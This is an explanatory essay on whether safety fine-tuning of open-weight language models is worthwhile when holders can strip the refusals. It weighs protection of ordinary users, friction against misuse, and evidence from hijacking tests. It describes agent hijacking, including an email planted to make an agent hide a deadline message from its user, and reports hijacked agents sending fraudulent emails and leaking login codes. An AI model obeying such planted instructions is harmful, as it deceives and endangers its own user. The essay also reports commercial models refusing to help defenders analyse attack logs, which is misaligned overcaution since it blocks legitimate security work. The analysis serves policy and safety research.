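# Why developers safety-tune open-weight AI models when the safeguards can be removed

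## What safety fine-tuning does, and what the holder of the weights controls

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets by training the program on a very large body of writing. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Many of the best-known models run only on their developers' servers, and users reach them through an app or a paid connection. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the best open-weight models only four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking skill.

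Before release, developers usually give an open-weight model safety fine-tuning, which is extra training after the main training run that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful replies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes this training as a core component of modern language models. Yet anyone who downloads the weights can easily switch the refusals off. Whether the training is still worthwhile depends on what it changes in a model and who can undo it.

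### How a model produces a reply

A model builds a reply from tokens, which are chunks of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary typically contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each one. The software running the model then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until it picks a special end token or the text reaches its maximum length. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives an example in which, after the words "The study found that", a model might give "participants" a probability of 8%, "women" 6%, "men" 5% and "students" 3%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens.

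The picking step is called decoding. The simplest method always picks the most probable token, but this produces repetitive text and gives the same reply to the same input every time. Most software instead picks a token at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. A low temperature favors the most probable tokens more strongly, while a high one gives less probable tokens a better chance. The weights and the input determine the probabilities before this adjustment, but whoever runs the model controls the decoding.

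A whole reply therefore has a probability too. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, writes it as a product over the tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$ of the text that follows an opening $W_0$:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T \mid W_0)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},W_0)$$

This formula does not mark any reply as allowed or forbidden. Training can make a reply more or less likely but not impossible, because, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, every token keeps a positive probability at any temperature. Some decoding rules exclude the least likely tokens, but the decoding software does this without changing the weights.

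### How the training shifts the probabilities

The main training run produces a base model, which continues text fluently and has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it further on examples of good replies, or have people rate its replies and reward the kind that raters prefer. When the examples and ratings concern harmful requests, this training nudges the weights so that the model becomes more likely to start its reply with a refusal and less likely to start with a helpful answer. As an invented example, suppose safety fine-tuning raises the probability that a reply starts with a refusal from 5% to 98%. Other openings still have a combined probability of 2%, and whatever the base model had learned about the subject is still in the weights.

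Researchers can observe this shift by running the two versions side by side. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model answer 1,000 questions and checked how the base model would have ranked each token the tuned model chose. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that shifted were mostly words that affected the manner of an answer, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". Most of the words that carried the facts were already the base model's first choice.

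Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, made a similar comparison on harmful questions only, using a small Qwen model. The tokens whose probability had risen most after tuning included "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". To check that these words mattered, they raised the probability of the top 50 tokens in the base model. The share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful reply fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they raised random tokens instead, the share was 35.0%. A modest increase in the probability of a few dozen common words can thus produce much of a model's apparent caution.

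Both experiments used models of about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. Most of the questions in the 2023 study were harmless, so its 77.7% figure reflects how a model becomes an assistant in general more than how it learns to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, finds that gains in ability increasingly come from the later stages of training, so a model's abilities no longer all come from its main training run. Refusals, though, still fit the older view that fine-tuning changes how a model behaves more than what it can do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites 2024 work by Jain and colleagues, who argued that safety fine-tuning often acts as a suppressive "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*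 (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that knowledge is hard to remove from a model once learned, which is one reason some developers now try to filter dangerous material out of the training data.

### A hosted model and a downloaded one

When a company keeps the weights and sells access, refusal training is one safeguard among several. The company can also use a separate program to filter what goes into the model or comes out of it, monitor use, close the accounts of people who break its rules, and repair the model later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that people were downloading more than three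 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but can't reach the copies already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned in advance that the company would be unable to add protections or revoke access after release.

A person or organisation that runs its own copy of the weights (a "holder") controls nearly everything the company would otherwise have controlled. The holder chooses the decoding settings and writes the whole input, including the standing instructions that a company would normally place before the user's message. A developer may publish an external filter alongside the weights, but the holder need not run it, and Casper and colleagues call disabling such tools trivial. The developer also can't monitor or ban users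 because, as AISI observes, both require control over access.

The remaining safeguard is in the weights, which the holder can also change. Holders can remove refusals cheaply, and *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this as true of self-run open-weight models in general, however well a given model resists manipulative prompts. Thousands of model copies with their refusals deliberately removed are already in circulation.

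Many people, however, use an open-weight model through a host, a company that runs it and sells or gives others access. The host chooses the decoding settings and can restore filters, monitoring and bans, so the same model can behave differently depending on where it runs. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with the decoding settings Z.ai recommends. It cautioned that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

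### Who comes up against the training

Most discussion of removable safeguards is about determined misusers, who will put time, skill or money into getting harmful help and can obtain the weights themselves if necessary. Casual misusers would do harm if it were easy but would put little effort into it. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction. They expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from open-weight models, and they are concerned about the highly motivated ones. Published copies with the safeguards already removed blur the distinction somewhat, since downloading one takes little more skill than downloading the original.

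Safety assessments often don't specify which kind of attacker they mean. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reviewed how developers describe attackers and found that their assumptions were often implicit or inconsistent. Zhang proposes stating six things about an attacker before any test begins: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The proposal concerns weapons and cyberattacks, but the same approach is useful for other kinds of misuse. The fact that a safeguard can be removed matters a great deal if the attacker is a group with a programmer and a month to spare, but much less if it is someone who impulsively types a vile request into a phone and gives up when the model refuses.

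An ordinary user of a hosted product who means no harm never handles the weights and can adjust the decoding only as far as the host permits. This user may still get a harmful reply, for instance after asking about medicines or self-harm.

An integrator, a developer who builds a product on an open-weight model, may hold the weights or rent access from a host. A bank that wants a customer-service assistant has good reason to keep the model's refusals, but it can lose them by accident. Wang and colleagues note that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often fail to detect the damage. Integrators also start with less protection than customers of a closed service. OpenAI tells integrators that they may have to add their own safeguards to match those built into its products.

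The last group consists of outsiders who attack someone else's AI agent, a model connected to tools so that it can, for example, read mail or change a calendar for its user. In agent hijacking, an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent will read, hoping that it will act on them against its own user. The outsider controls only a small part of the input, and doesn't control the decoding or the weights. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in a simulated office, with instructions planted in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 published attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. Against attacks that an automated system refined for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not as long as the closed American ones.

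Only someone who holds a model's weights can change them or control decoding, and most of these people either lack that control or are unlikely to use it to remove the refusals. Ordinary users and hijackers have no access to the weights. Integrators, even those who run the model themselves, generally want to keep the refusals, and casual misusers may never go to the trouble of removing them.

### The argument from removability

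The case against bothering with safety fine-tuning can now be put as a short argument:

1. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals cheaply.
2. A safeguard cannot stop people who can remove it cheaply and want to.
3. So the refusals cannot stop a determined holder.
4. So the training has no purpose.

The evidence supports the claim about cheap removal, and a determined holder is indeed free to go ahead. But it takes a further assumption to get from there to "no purpose", namely that stopping a determined holder was the only thing the training was for. Anyone who makes that assumption should accept the conclusion. Developers and their defenders mostly don't make it. They offer four other purposes:

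- The training protects ordinary users, who would otherwise meet harmful replies in products they did not build and cannot alter.
- It slows misuse by adding friction, meaning effort, skill, time or money that some would-be misusers will not spend.
- It limits the developer's liability, by giving the company something to point to when a court or regulator asks what precautions it took.
- It sets norms, so that other developers, hosts and integrators come to treat refusal of harmful requests as the expected standard.

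None of these arguments depends on the safeguard being permanent. Any of them could still be false, and the training could be useless for other reasons or cause harm itself.

Judging whether safety fine-tuning serves each purpose requires comparing the release of a model with that training to the release of the same model without it, all else equal. The "marginal risk" that Bengio and colleagues discuss instead compares releasing a model with not releasing it. A release could add a good deal of risk and still add less than it would have without the training.

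Researchers cannot observe the same release both with and without safety training, so they use stand-ins. A base model is the obvious stand-in for the version without it, but it also lacks the other training that makes an assistant useful, and the one that Wang and colleagues tested gave harmful replies to only a third of harmful prompts even before they intervened. A copy with its safeguards stripped is closer in ability, but the people who seek one out are not a random sample of users. Some models are also released without safeguards. According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), the French company Mistral published some of its weights that way so that users could "test and refine moderation". For a clean test, Mistral would have had to release an otherwise identical model with safety training, at the same time and to the same public.

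Many published safety tests cover a model only with its trained-in safeguards active. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, so its hijacking result cannot show how much of the model's resistance came from safety fine-tuning and how much came from a general ability to keep following its own user's instructions.

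## The view that safety tuning protects ordinary users

Protecting ordinary users is the least demanding of the four purposes for safety training, because these users are not trying to get around it. Someone who tells a companion app about a bad week does not want encouragement to self-harm, and a parent who buys a talking toy does not want it to bring up sex. If safety fine-tuning makes such replies rarer in the products people use, it has some value even if someone else with a copy of the weights can easily undo it.

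### The argument from accidental harm

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar made an early and still forceful case for this view in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* (2023). Studies had just shown how easily chatbots' refusals could be broken, and some commentators had panicked. They thought these commentators had misunderstood what the training was for. They used "model alignment" to mean every technique that modifies the model itself, including safety fine-tuning.

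They claim first that alignment had largely solved the problem of chatbots producing toxic text for people who had not asked for it. GPT-3, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, could already write a homework essay. But even an innocent phrase like "Two Muslims walked into a" could lead it to produce an offensive stereotype, and no company could sell that to the public. Meta released a model called Galactica a couple of weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. ChatGPT users could still get toxic text, but only if they tried to.

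They next argue that alignment is pointless against skilled or well-funded adversaries. A government can train its own model. A scammer or a terrorist group with a small budget can pay someone to remove the safety training from an open-weight model, and copies without it were already circulating when the paper was written. Society therefore has to defend the targets of attacks, such as social media and software, whatever developers do to their models. On this view, a programmer's ability to remove a model's refusals is no more a flaw than an adult's ability to open a childproof bottle, because neither safeguard is meant to stop those people.

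That leaves everyday users who occasionally do something harmful, such as a teenager who wants dozens of bullying messages that seem to come from different people. For these users, the authors claim, alignment is one of several defenses. Regular people "use products, not technologies", and a product can hide the decoding settings, scan for known tricks and close accounts, so the training only has to make misuse harder.

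They compare alignment with software security and content moderation to show how much failure it can tolerate. In software security, a single failure can be catastrophic and irreversible. In content moderation, which removes abusive posts from social media, a single failure usually does little damage, though many together can do a lot. They think an ordinary chatbot is more like content moderation, and that alignment is a big improvement on moderation as social media companies practice it. Moderators mostly react after the fact, while an aligned model can often recognize a harmful request of a kind its developer never thought of. If the model fails, the company can still check its logs and block the offender.

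The historical part of this argument is its strongest, though GPT-3 and ChatGPT differed in much more than safety training. "Largely solved" now looks too generous, because the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 showed that a heavily trained chatbot could still harm people who meant no harm. The essay did say that alignment is hard to get right and that some aligned chatbots had been harmful anyway.

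The bigger difficulty is that the comparison was meant mostly for chatbots run by the companies that made them. When a product runs on an open-weight model, the other lines of defense exist only if the integrator or its host adds them. A small company may have no filter and nobody reading the logs. Its users then depend more on the safety training in the weights, which strengthens the case for doing that training. But the comparison is also less reassuring, because it is less likely that anyone will catch what the model misses.

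Integrators could take an untuned model and do the safety training themselves, but few would want to. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) say in *Llama 2* that the training that makes a model usable and safe can require significant computing power and human labor, and that their own took several months. If the developer does this work once, integrators don't each have to repeat it, and those who would have skipped it still start with a safety-tuned model.

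*AI safety is not a model property*, a later essay on the same site, argues that safety depends on context that the model lacks. A model asked to write an email, for example, lacks the information to distinguish marketing from the start of a fraud. This argument is less of an objection to tuning that protects ordinary users, because the essay is mainly about misuse and says that the argument applies less strongly to accidents and toxic output. That seems right. When a reply encourages a distressed person to self-harm, the harm is in the words of the reply, and the model usually has enough context from the conversation to avoid them.

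### Llama 2 and the standard Meta applied

Meta's release of Llama 2 in July 2023 is an example of a developer applying a standard to a model's behavior as shipped. Touvron and colleagues trained the model in four sizes, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion weights, each as a base model and as a chat model with safety fine-tuning. Meta published three of the sizes and delayed the 34-billion one "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Red teaming means having people attack a model to find its bad behavior before the public does.

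This decision would have been odd if Meta had mainly feared that people would remove the safeguards. In the same release it published base models in the other three sizes, including the largest. These had no safety fine-tuning, so anyone who wanted an unrestrained Llama 2 could download one. Meta's tests also fit the view that safety tuning protects ordinary users. Human raters looked for safety violations in the chat models' replies to about 2,000 prompts written to provoke unsafe answers. Touvron and colleagues told developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before deploying the chat models, because Meta had tested only in English and could not cover every situation.

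Meta's decision to hold back the 34-billion-parameter base model as well fits this view less well, because it published other base models with no safety fine-tuning. Perhaps it preferred to release the base and chat versions together. The delay also seems to have become permanent, as Epoch AI's *Llama 2-34B* page still lists the model's weights as closed. The episode is therefore good evidence that Meta cared how its chat models behaved before anyone modified them, but weaker evidence that this was its only concern.

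### Holders who want the safeguard

The same reasoning applies to many people who do hold the weights. A firm that uses an AI agent to sort its staff's email may sometimes find the model's refusals irritating. It could remove whatever training helps the agent ignore a stranger's instructions, but it would gain nothing by making the agent easier to hijack.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a firm has to fear. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. One of the emails, disguised as marketing, contains instructions for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the summary looks complete and the user misses the deadline.

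Models vary widely in how easily they can be hijacked this way. In September 2025, CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks covering hijacking, ability and resistance to misuse. In earlier work, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes a hijacking test suite in which an agent uses simulated tools in four settings, including an office and a bank, and testers check whether a planted instruction can divert it from its task.

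NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that R1 tried to send out the one-time codes that protect a login 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that in one set of tests, V3.1 produced fraudulent emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none.

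These large gaps matter to anyone choosing a model for an agent, but they are weaker evidence about safety fine-tuning. CAISI compared models from different developers, and DeepSeek and OpenAI differ in their data, their methods and the ability of their models, so the gaps cannot be attributed to one stage of training. The test set-up may also have differed. Ticong says that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the vendors' services, but this can only be true of the open-weight models. Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can download GPT-5 or Opus 4, and the companies' filters may have improved those models' results.

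In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, its final message to the user gave no hint of it. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although Gemini is a closed model, open-weight models were generally weaker than the Claude and GPT families. When the researchers replayed 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, 53% succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 2.5% against Opus 4.5.

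General ability does not seem to be the main reason some models resist hijacking better than others. Scores on a hard science exam correlated only weakly, and not significantly, with resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, but attacks on them succeeded 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model's family and "training recipe" matter more. They also found coding agents harder to hijack than agents using other tools, and suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training data. This is the closest thing here to a direct link between safety training and resistance, but it is a guess about one pattern in the results.

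Closed models do not always resist attacks better than open-weight ones. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested attacks on the resources that an agent relies on. The attacks succeeded 89.6% of the time against OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 and 84.1% against the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Any advantage that training gave GPT-5.5 against planted instructions did not carry over to this kind of attack. An open-weight model can also do well. In CAISI's tests, no published attack hijacked GLM-5.2.

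A firm running agents therefore has good reason to want a model whose developer has trained it to resist, and equally good reason not to rely on the training alone. Narayanan and colleagues made an exception for this case in 2023. They thought the software-security comparison was correct where a model can read someone's mail, and called it "extremely dubious" to treat alignment as the primary defense. Dziemian and colleagues likewise call for limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the agent's controls. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that comparisons like this one can inform a buyer's choice of model.

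### Losing the safeguard by accident

The main objection to this view is that integrators damage the safeguards without meaning to. A company that wants a model to write in its house style, or to answer questions about its product catalog, may fine-tune it on its own harmless documents and weaken its refusals in the process. If that happens routinely, the developer's safety tuning is lost before any customer sees the product.

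The best-known paper on this finding is Qi, Zeng and colleagues' *Fine-tuning aligned language models compromises safety, even when users do not intend to!* (2024). *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which training on innocuous, general-purpose data partly removed a model's guardrails. The objection holds only if the loss is nearly complete, and a newer measurement suggests that it often isn't. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues found the loss from ordinary harmless data "comparatively modest" in their tests, though some harmless data did far more damage. Their models had between three and eight billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

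This effect is real, but it does not make the original training pointless. A model that has lost some of its safeguards still has the rest, while a model that was never safety-tuned has none. Integrators who only write instructions for the model, without fine-tuning it, avoid the problem. Those who do fine-tune it can look for ways to limit the damage. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) is part of a body of research on keeping a model safe through later training or restoring its safety afterwards. Honest integrators have good reason to use such methods, whereas a determined misuser would leave them out.

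A more worrying version of the objection is that safety tuning may give firms false confidence. A firm that downloads a well-known chat model may assume that somebody has already made it safe, whereas a firm that downloads a base model knows that nobody has. If the first firm then fine-tunes the model and skips its own tests, the safety tuning will have done some harm by discouraging other precautions. Even if the firm runs tests, it may learn little, because standard tests can miss the damage and fine-tuning can make safety scores inconsistent. Whether firms reason this way is an open question, and answering it would be more useful than another laboratory measurement of how much fine-tuning weakens a small model's safeguards.

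### Tests of real products

Researchers could test whether safety tuning protects ordinary users by building the same product on two versions of a model, one with safety fine-tuning and one without. People would use both as ordinary customers do, without trying to provoke either one, and the researchers would count the harmful replies that nobody asked for. If the two counts were about the same, the training would not be protecting these users.

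Llama 2 provides half of this test. Touvron and colleagues ran the base and chat models on ToxiGen, a set of prompts that mention minority groups, to measure a harm close to the one in the GPT-3 example. The 70-billion-parameter base model produced toxic text for about a quarter of the prompts, and the chat model for almost none. The two versions share the same main training run, so this is much better evidence than any comparison between different companies' models. But the chat model was also trained to be a helpful assistant, and that alone may have prevented some of the toxic text. The result is also from 2023 and covers only one kind of harm, tested outside any product.

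Consumer groups have examined real products, especially toys that talk to children through a language model, though without untuned versions for comparison. These toys are a good example for the argument that safety tuning protects users, because children can do so little to protect themselves. Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay calls it "ridiculous to expect young children to avoid potential harm here", in a statement reported by OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025).

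The U.S. Public Interest Research Group (PIRG) tested four such toys for its annual safety report in November 2025. In a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), PIRG says the toys' guardrails varied in effectiveness and could at times "break down entirely". One toy discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas that the testers "had not brought up", which is the kind of reply the test should count. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, some toys would also tell a child where to find matches or knives. PIRG notes that the toys largely use the same technology as chatbots for adults, so a model that behaves as its developer intended may still be unsuitable for a five-year-old.

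Common Sense Media (2026), an organisation that reviews media for families, found that 27% of the outputs from the toys it tested were not appropriate for children, even though all the toys had guardrails around sensitive topics. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that the testers used three popular toys and that the inappropriate replies touched on self-harm, drugs and unsafe role play. The figure depends heavily on what the testers chose to say to the toys. It shows that many harmful replies get past the guardrails, but not how many the guardrails prevent, because the share without them could have been 30% or 90%.

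Whether a toy runs on an open-weight model is often unclear. OpenAI banned FoloToy, which makes an AI teddy bear, from its services. FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said that the company's access was still revoked. Futurism suggests that FoloToy may have opened a new account under another name or may be using one of OpenAI's open-weight models. If it is using an open-weight model, the ban would have achieved little, and the training in the model's weights would be OpenAI's only remaining safeguard for children who use the toy.

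AI companions and tutors deserve the same scrutiny, but no published test seems to compare tuned and untuned versions of either. Such a test would not be hard to arrange, because testers could play the customers and no child or distressed person would have to talk to the untuned version. Getting a fair untuned version is harder, since base models and copies with their safeguards removed both differ from the tuned model in more than safety tuning. The developer is best placed to make one, because it can repeat the training that makes the model a useful assistant and leave out only the safety examples.

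## The view that safety tuning slows misuse

People who want harmful help and get a refusal can reword the request, look up a trick that gets past the refusal, try another model, or work out how to get and run a copy without refusals. Each takes effort, and some people will give up at each point. If 30% gave up at each of four steps, only about 24% would get through all four, although no single step would stop most people.

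On this view, a safeguard can be worth having even if anyone who persists will get past it. Getting past it takes time, and repeated attempts on a hosted model may leave traces, such as twenty versions of the same refused request from one account.

People who argue that safety tuning slows misuse tend to make modest claims for it. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. They write that practical methods of resisting such tampering "can only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about external filters, which still "deter unsophisticated actors" even though anyone with the weights can leave them out. The same reasoning should apply to refusals, which take more effort to remove than filters. Z.ai, itself an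 open-weight developer, wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

How hard safeguards must be to remove depends on who is trying to remove them. Casper and colleagues doubt that developers can yet make models resistant enough to pose a meaningful barrier. They note that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile retraining, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. That would do little to deter a determined misuser, but it may be enough to deter someone who has never heard of fine-tuning.

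### The harm that friction prevents

A simple model makes the argument easier to check. Divide would-be misusers into groups, and let $N_i$ be the number of people in group $i$, $g_i$ the share who give up because of the safeguard, and $h_i$ the harm each of them would otherwise have done. If $C$ is the cost of refusing legitimate requests, the net value of the safeguard is

$$V=\sum_i N_i\,g_i\,h_i-C$$

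The share $g_i$ is easy to overstate. It should exclude people who would have lost interest anyway and people who give up on this model but get the same help from another.

The cost $C$ can be substantial. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), Hugging Face staff asked commercial models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis using a copy of GLM-5.2 that they ran themselves. The models that refused were hosted, but a refusal trained into an open-weight model can delay a defender in the same way.

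The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 casual misusers would each do 1 unit of harm and 100 determined misusers would each do 100 units, so each group would do 10,000 units in total. Suppose also that refusing legitimate requests does 2,000 units of harm.

| Situation | Casual misusers who give up | Determined misusers who give up | Harm prevented | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
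| Everyone must remove the refusals personally | 90% | 10% | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| One person shares a stripped copy that takes some effort to find and run | 30% | 1% | 3,100 | 1,100 |
| One person shares a stripped copy that is almost as easy to use as an app | 10% | 0% | 1,000 | −1,000 |

If removing the safeguards were much harder, so that 99% of the casual misusers and half of the determined ones would give up if they had to do it themselves, the net value in the first situation would rise from 8,000 to 12,900. It would stay the same in the other two, provided that one person still removed the safeguards and shared the result.

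The result also depends on how much harm the determined group can do. If each of them would do 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, the safeguard in the second situation still has a positive net value, but it prevents only about 1% of the total harm. Friction can therefore be worthwhile against harassment and petty fraud but do very little to prevent the worst things a skilled group might attempt.

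### One copy for everyone

Removal drops out of the second and third situations because a misuser takes the easier route. Let $r$ be the effort of removing the refusals, $s$ the effort of finding a copy that somebody else has stripped, and $u$ the effort of running a model oneself. The total obstacle is then

$$\min(r,s)+u$$

Once a copy without the safeguards is easier to find than to make, someone who wants to misuse the model faces only the effort of finding and running that copy, $s+u$, no matter how hard the safeguards were to remove.

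Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and argue that the interaction between these tiers matters more than any of them alone. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, so "low-resource users do not need to perform difficult modifications themselves".

Someone has to publish the first copy without safeguards, but that condition is easily met for a popular model. If 5,000 people were able to remove the safeguards and each had only a 0.1% chance of doing so and sharing the result, the chance that at least one would is $1-0.999^{5000}$, or about 99%. Making each person ten times less likely to do it would reduce the chance to about 39%. Safety training that is harder to remove could therefore help by delaying the first copy or by discouraging nearly everyone who might publish one, but discouraging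 only most of them would achieve little.

People must still find and run the copy, and developers have limited influence over how hard either is. Bengio and colleagues observe that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take models down, which they call "a significant barrier to many casual malicious users". This barrier depends on the sites' willingness to act, and motivated people can still get a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere.

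Larger models need much more hardware to run. Commey reports that the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for that model, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Someone with a laptop can use a copy of Kimi K3 stripped of its safeguards only if a host is willing to run it for them.

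Safety tuning accounts for only part of that effort. People who already run models at home would have to run an untuned release too, so tuning adds only the search for a stripped copy. It adds more for people who would otherwise have used a host. If the developer had released the model untuned and the host had added no safeguards, they could have typed their requests into a website. With a tuned model on the website, they have to find another host or obtain the hardware to run a stripped copy. The friction argument is therefore strongest for large models that most people use through hosts that keep the original version.

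Commey has published the closest thing to a full version of this calculation. It compares two open releases of the same model, one with default safeguards and one with minimal restrictions. In slightly simplified notation, the safeguarded release is better for society by

$$\Delta W=\frac{\delta m-\beta f d+\Delta b}{\rho}+\Delta I$$

Here $m$ is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse and $\delta$ is the share of it that the safeguards deter. The next term is the harm that people defending against attacks fail to prevent because the safeguards hinder them. It multiplies the defenders' capability $d$ by the fraction $f$ lost to this friction and by $\beta$, which converts capability into harm avoided. $\Delta b$ is the difference in other yearly benefits, $\rho$ is a discount rate, and $\Delta I$ is the one-off loss that the safeguarded release avoids because nobody can recall published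 weights. The expression omits sophisticated adversaries because Commey assumes that they remove the safeguards and gain equally from both releases.

The result depends on the assumptions. With $\beta$ set to 1 and Commey's illustrative values for everything else, the safeguards are worth having if they deter at least about a third of opportunistic misuse. Commey also ran 2,048 combinations of assumptions through a more elaborate model that included options for restricting access. Safeguarded open release came out best in 43.6% of them, and minimally restricted release in 6.8%.

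All of those combinations assumed that the safeguards deter at least 30% of opportunistic misuse, which limits how far the result supports safety tuning. The true share could be well below that if a copy without the safeguards is easy to find and run. Commey's list of quantities that nobody has measured includes the number of attackers who could act only with easy public access and the harm they would do.

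### Smaller packs of paracetamol

In September 1998 the British government limited packs of the painkiller paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops, hoping to reduce deaths from overdoses. The limit was a small obstacle, since a person could go to a second shop. Researchers followed the results for years.

Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, used the trend in England and Wales before pack sizes were reduced to estimate how many people would have died without the reduction. They counted suicides and deaths of undetermined intent involving paracetamol alone, with or without alcohol. They found about 17 fewer deaths per quarter than expected from the trend, a fall of 43%, or 765 deaths over eleven and a quarter years. A more cautious calculation, which assumed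 that deaths would not have kept rising, still gave a fall of 35%.

Researchers disagree about how much of the fall in paracetamol deaths the smaller packs caused. In an earlier study, *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, Morgan and colleagues compared the fall with the trend in other fatal poisonings. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, report that paracetamol deaths had fallen from an average of 212 a year to 154, yet Morgan and colleagues found little evidence that the rules were responsible.

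Hawton and colleagues later adjusted for a fall in other poisonings, and their estimate barely changed. But when they moved the starting date back nine months, to when smaller packs began to reach the shops, they no longer found a sudden drop at the time of the law. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol in the United Kingdom* adds that researchers saw no such benefits in Scotland. The rules probably saved lives in England and Wales, though the figure of 765 is less certain than it looks.

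The smaller packs seem to have worked in a way that doesn't fit the friction argument well. If people had given up, hospitals should have seen fewer overdoses, but Hawton and colleagues report no decline in hospital visits for non-fatal ones. They think that many people took whatever was in the house, and that after 1998 there was less of it. In terms of the model, the share who gave up hardly changed, while the harm from each attempt fell. A refusal might occasionally reduce harm in the same way, when someone gets only part of an answer from an AI model and settles for it, but a copy with its safeguards removed has no such limit.

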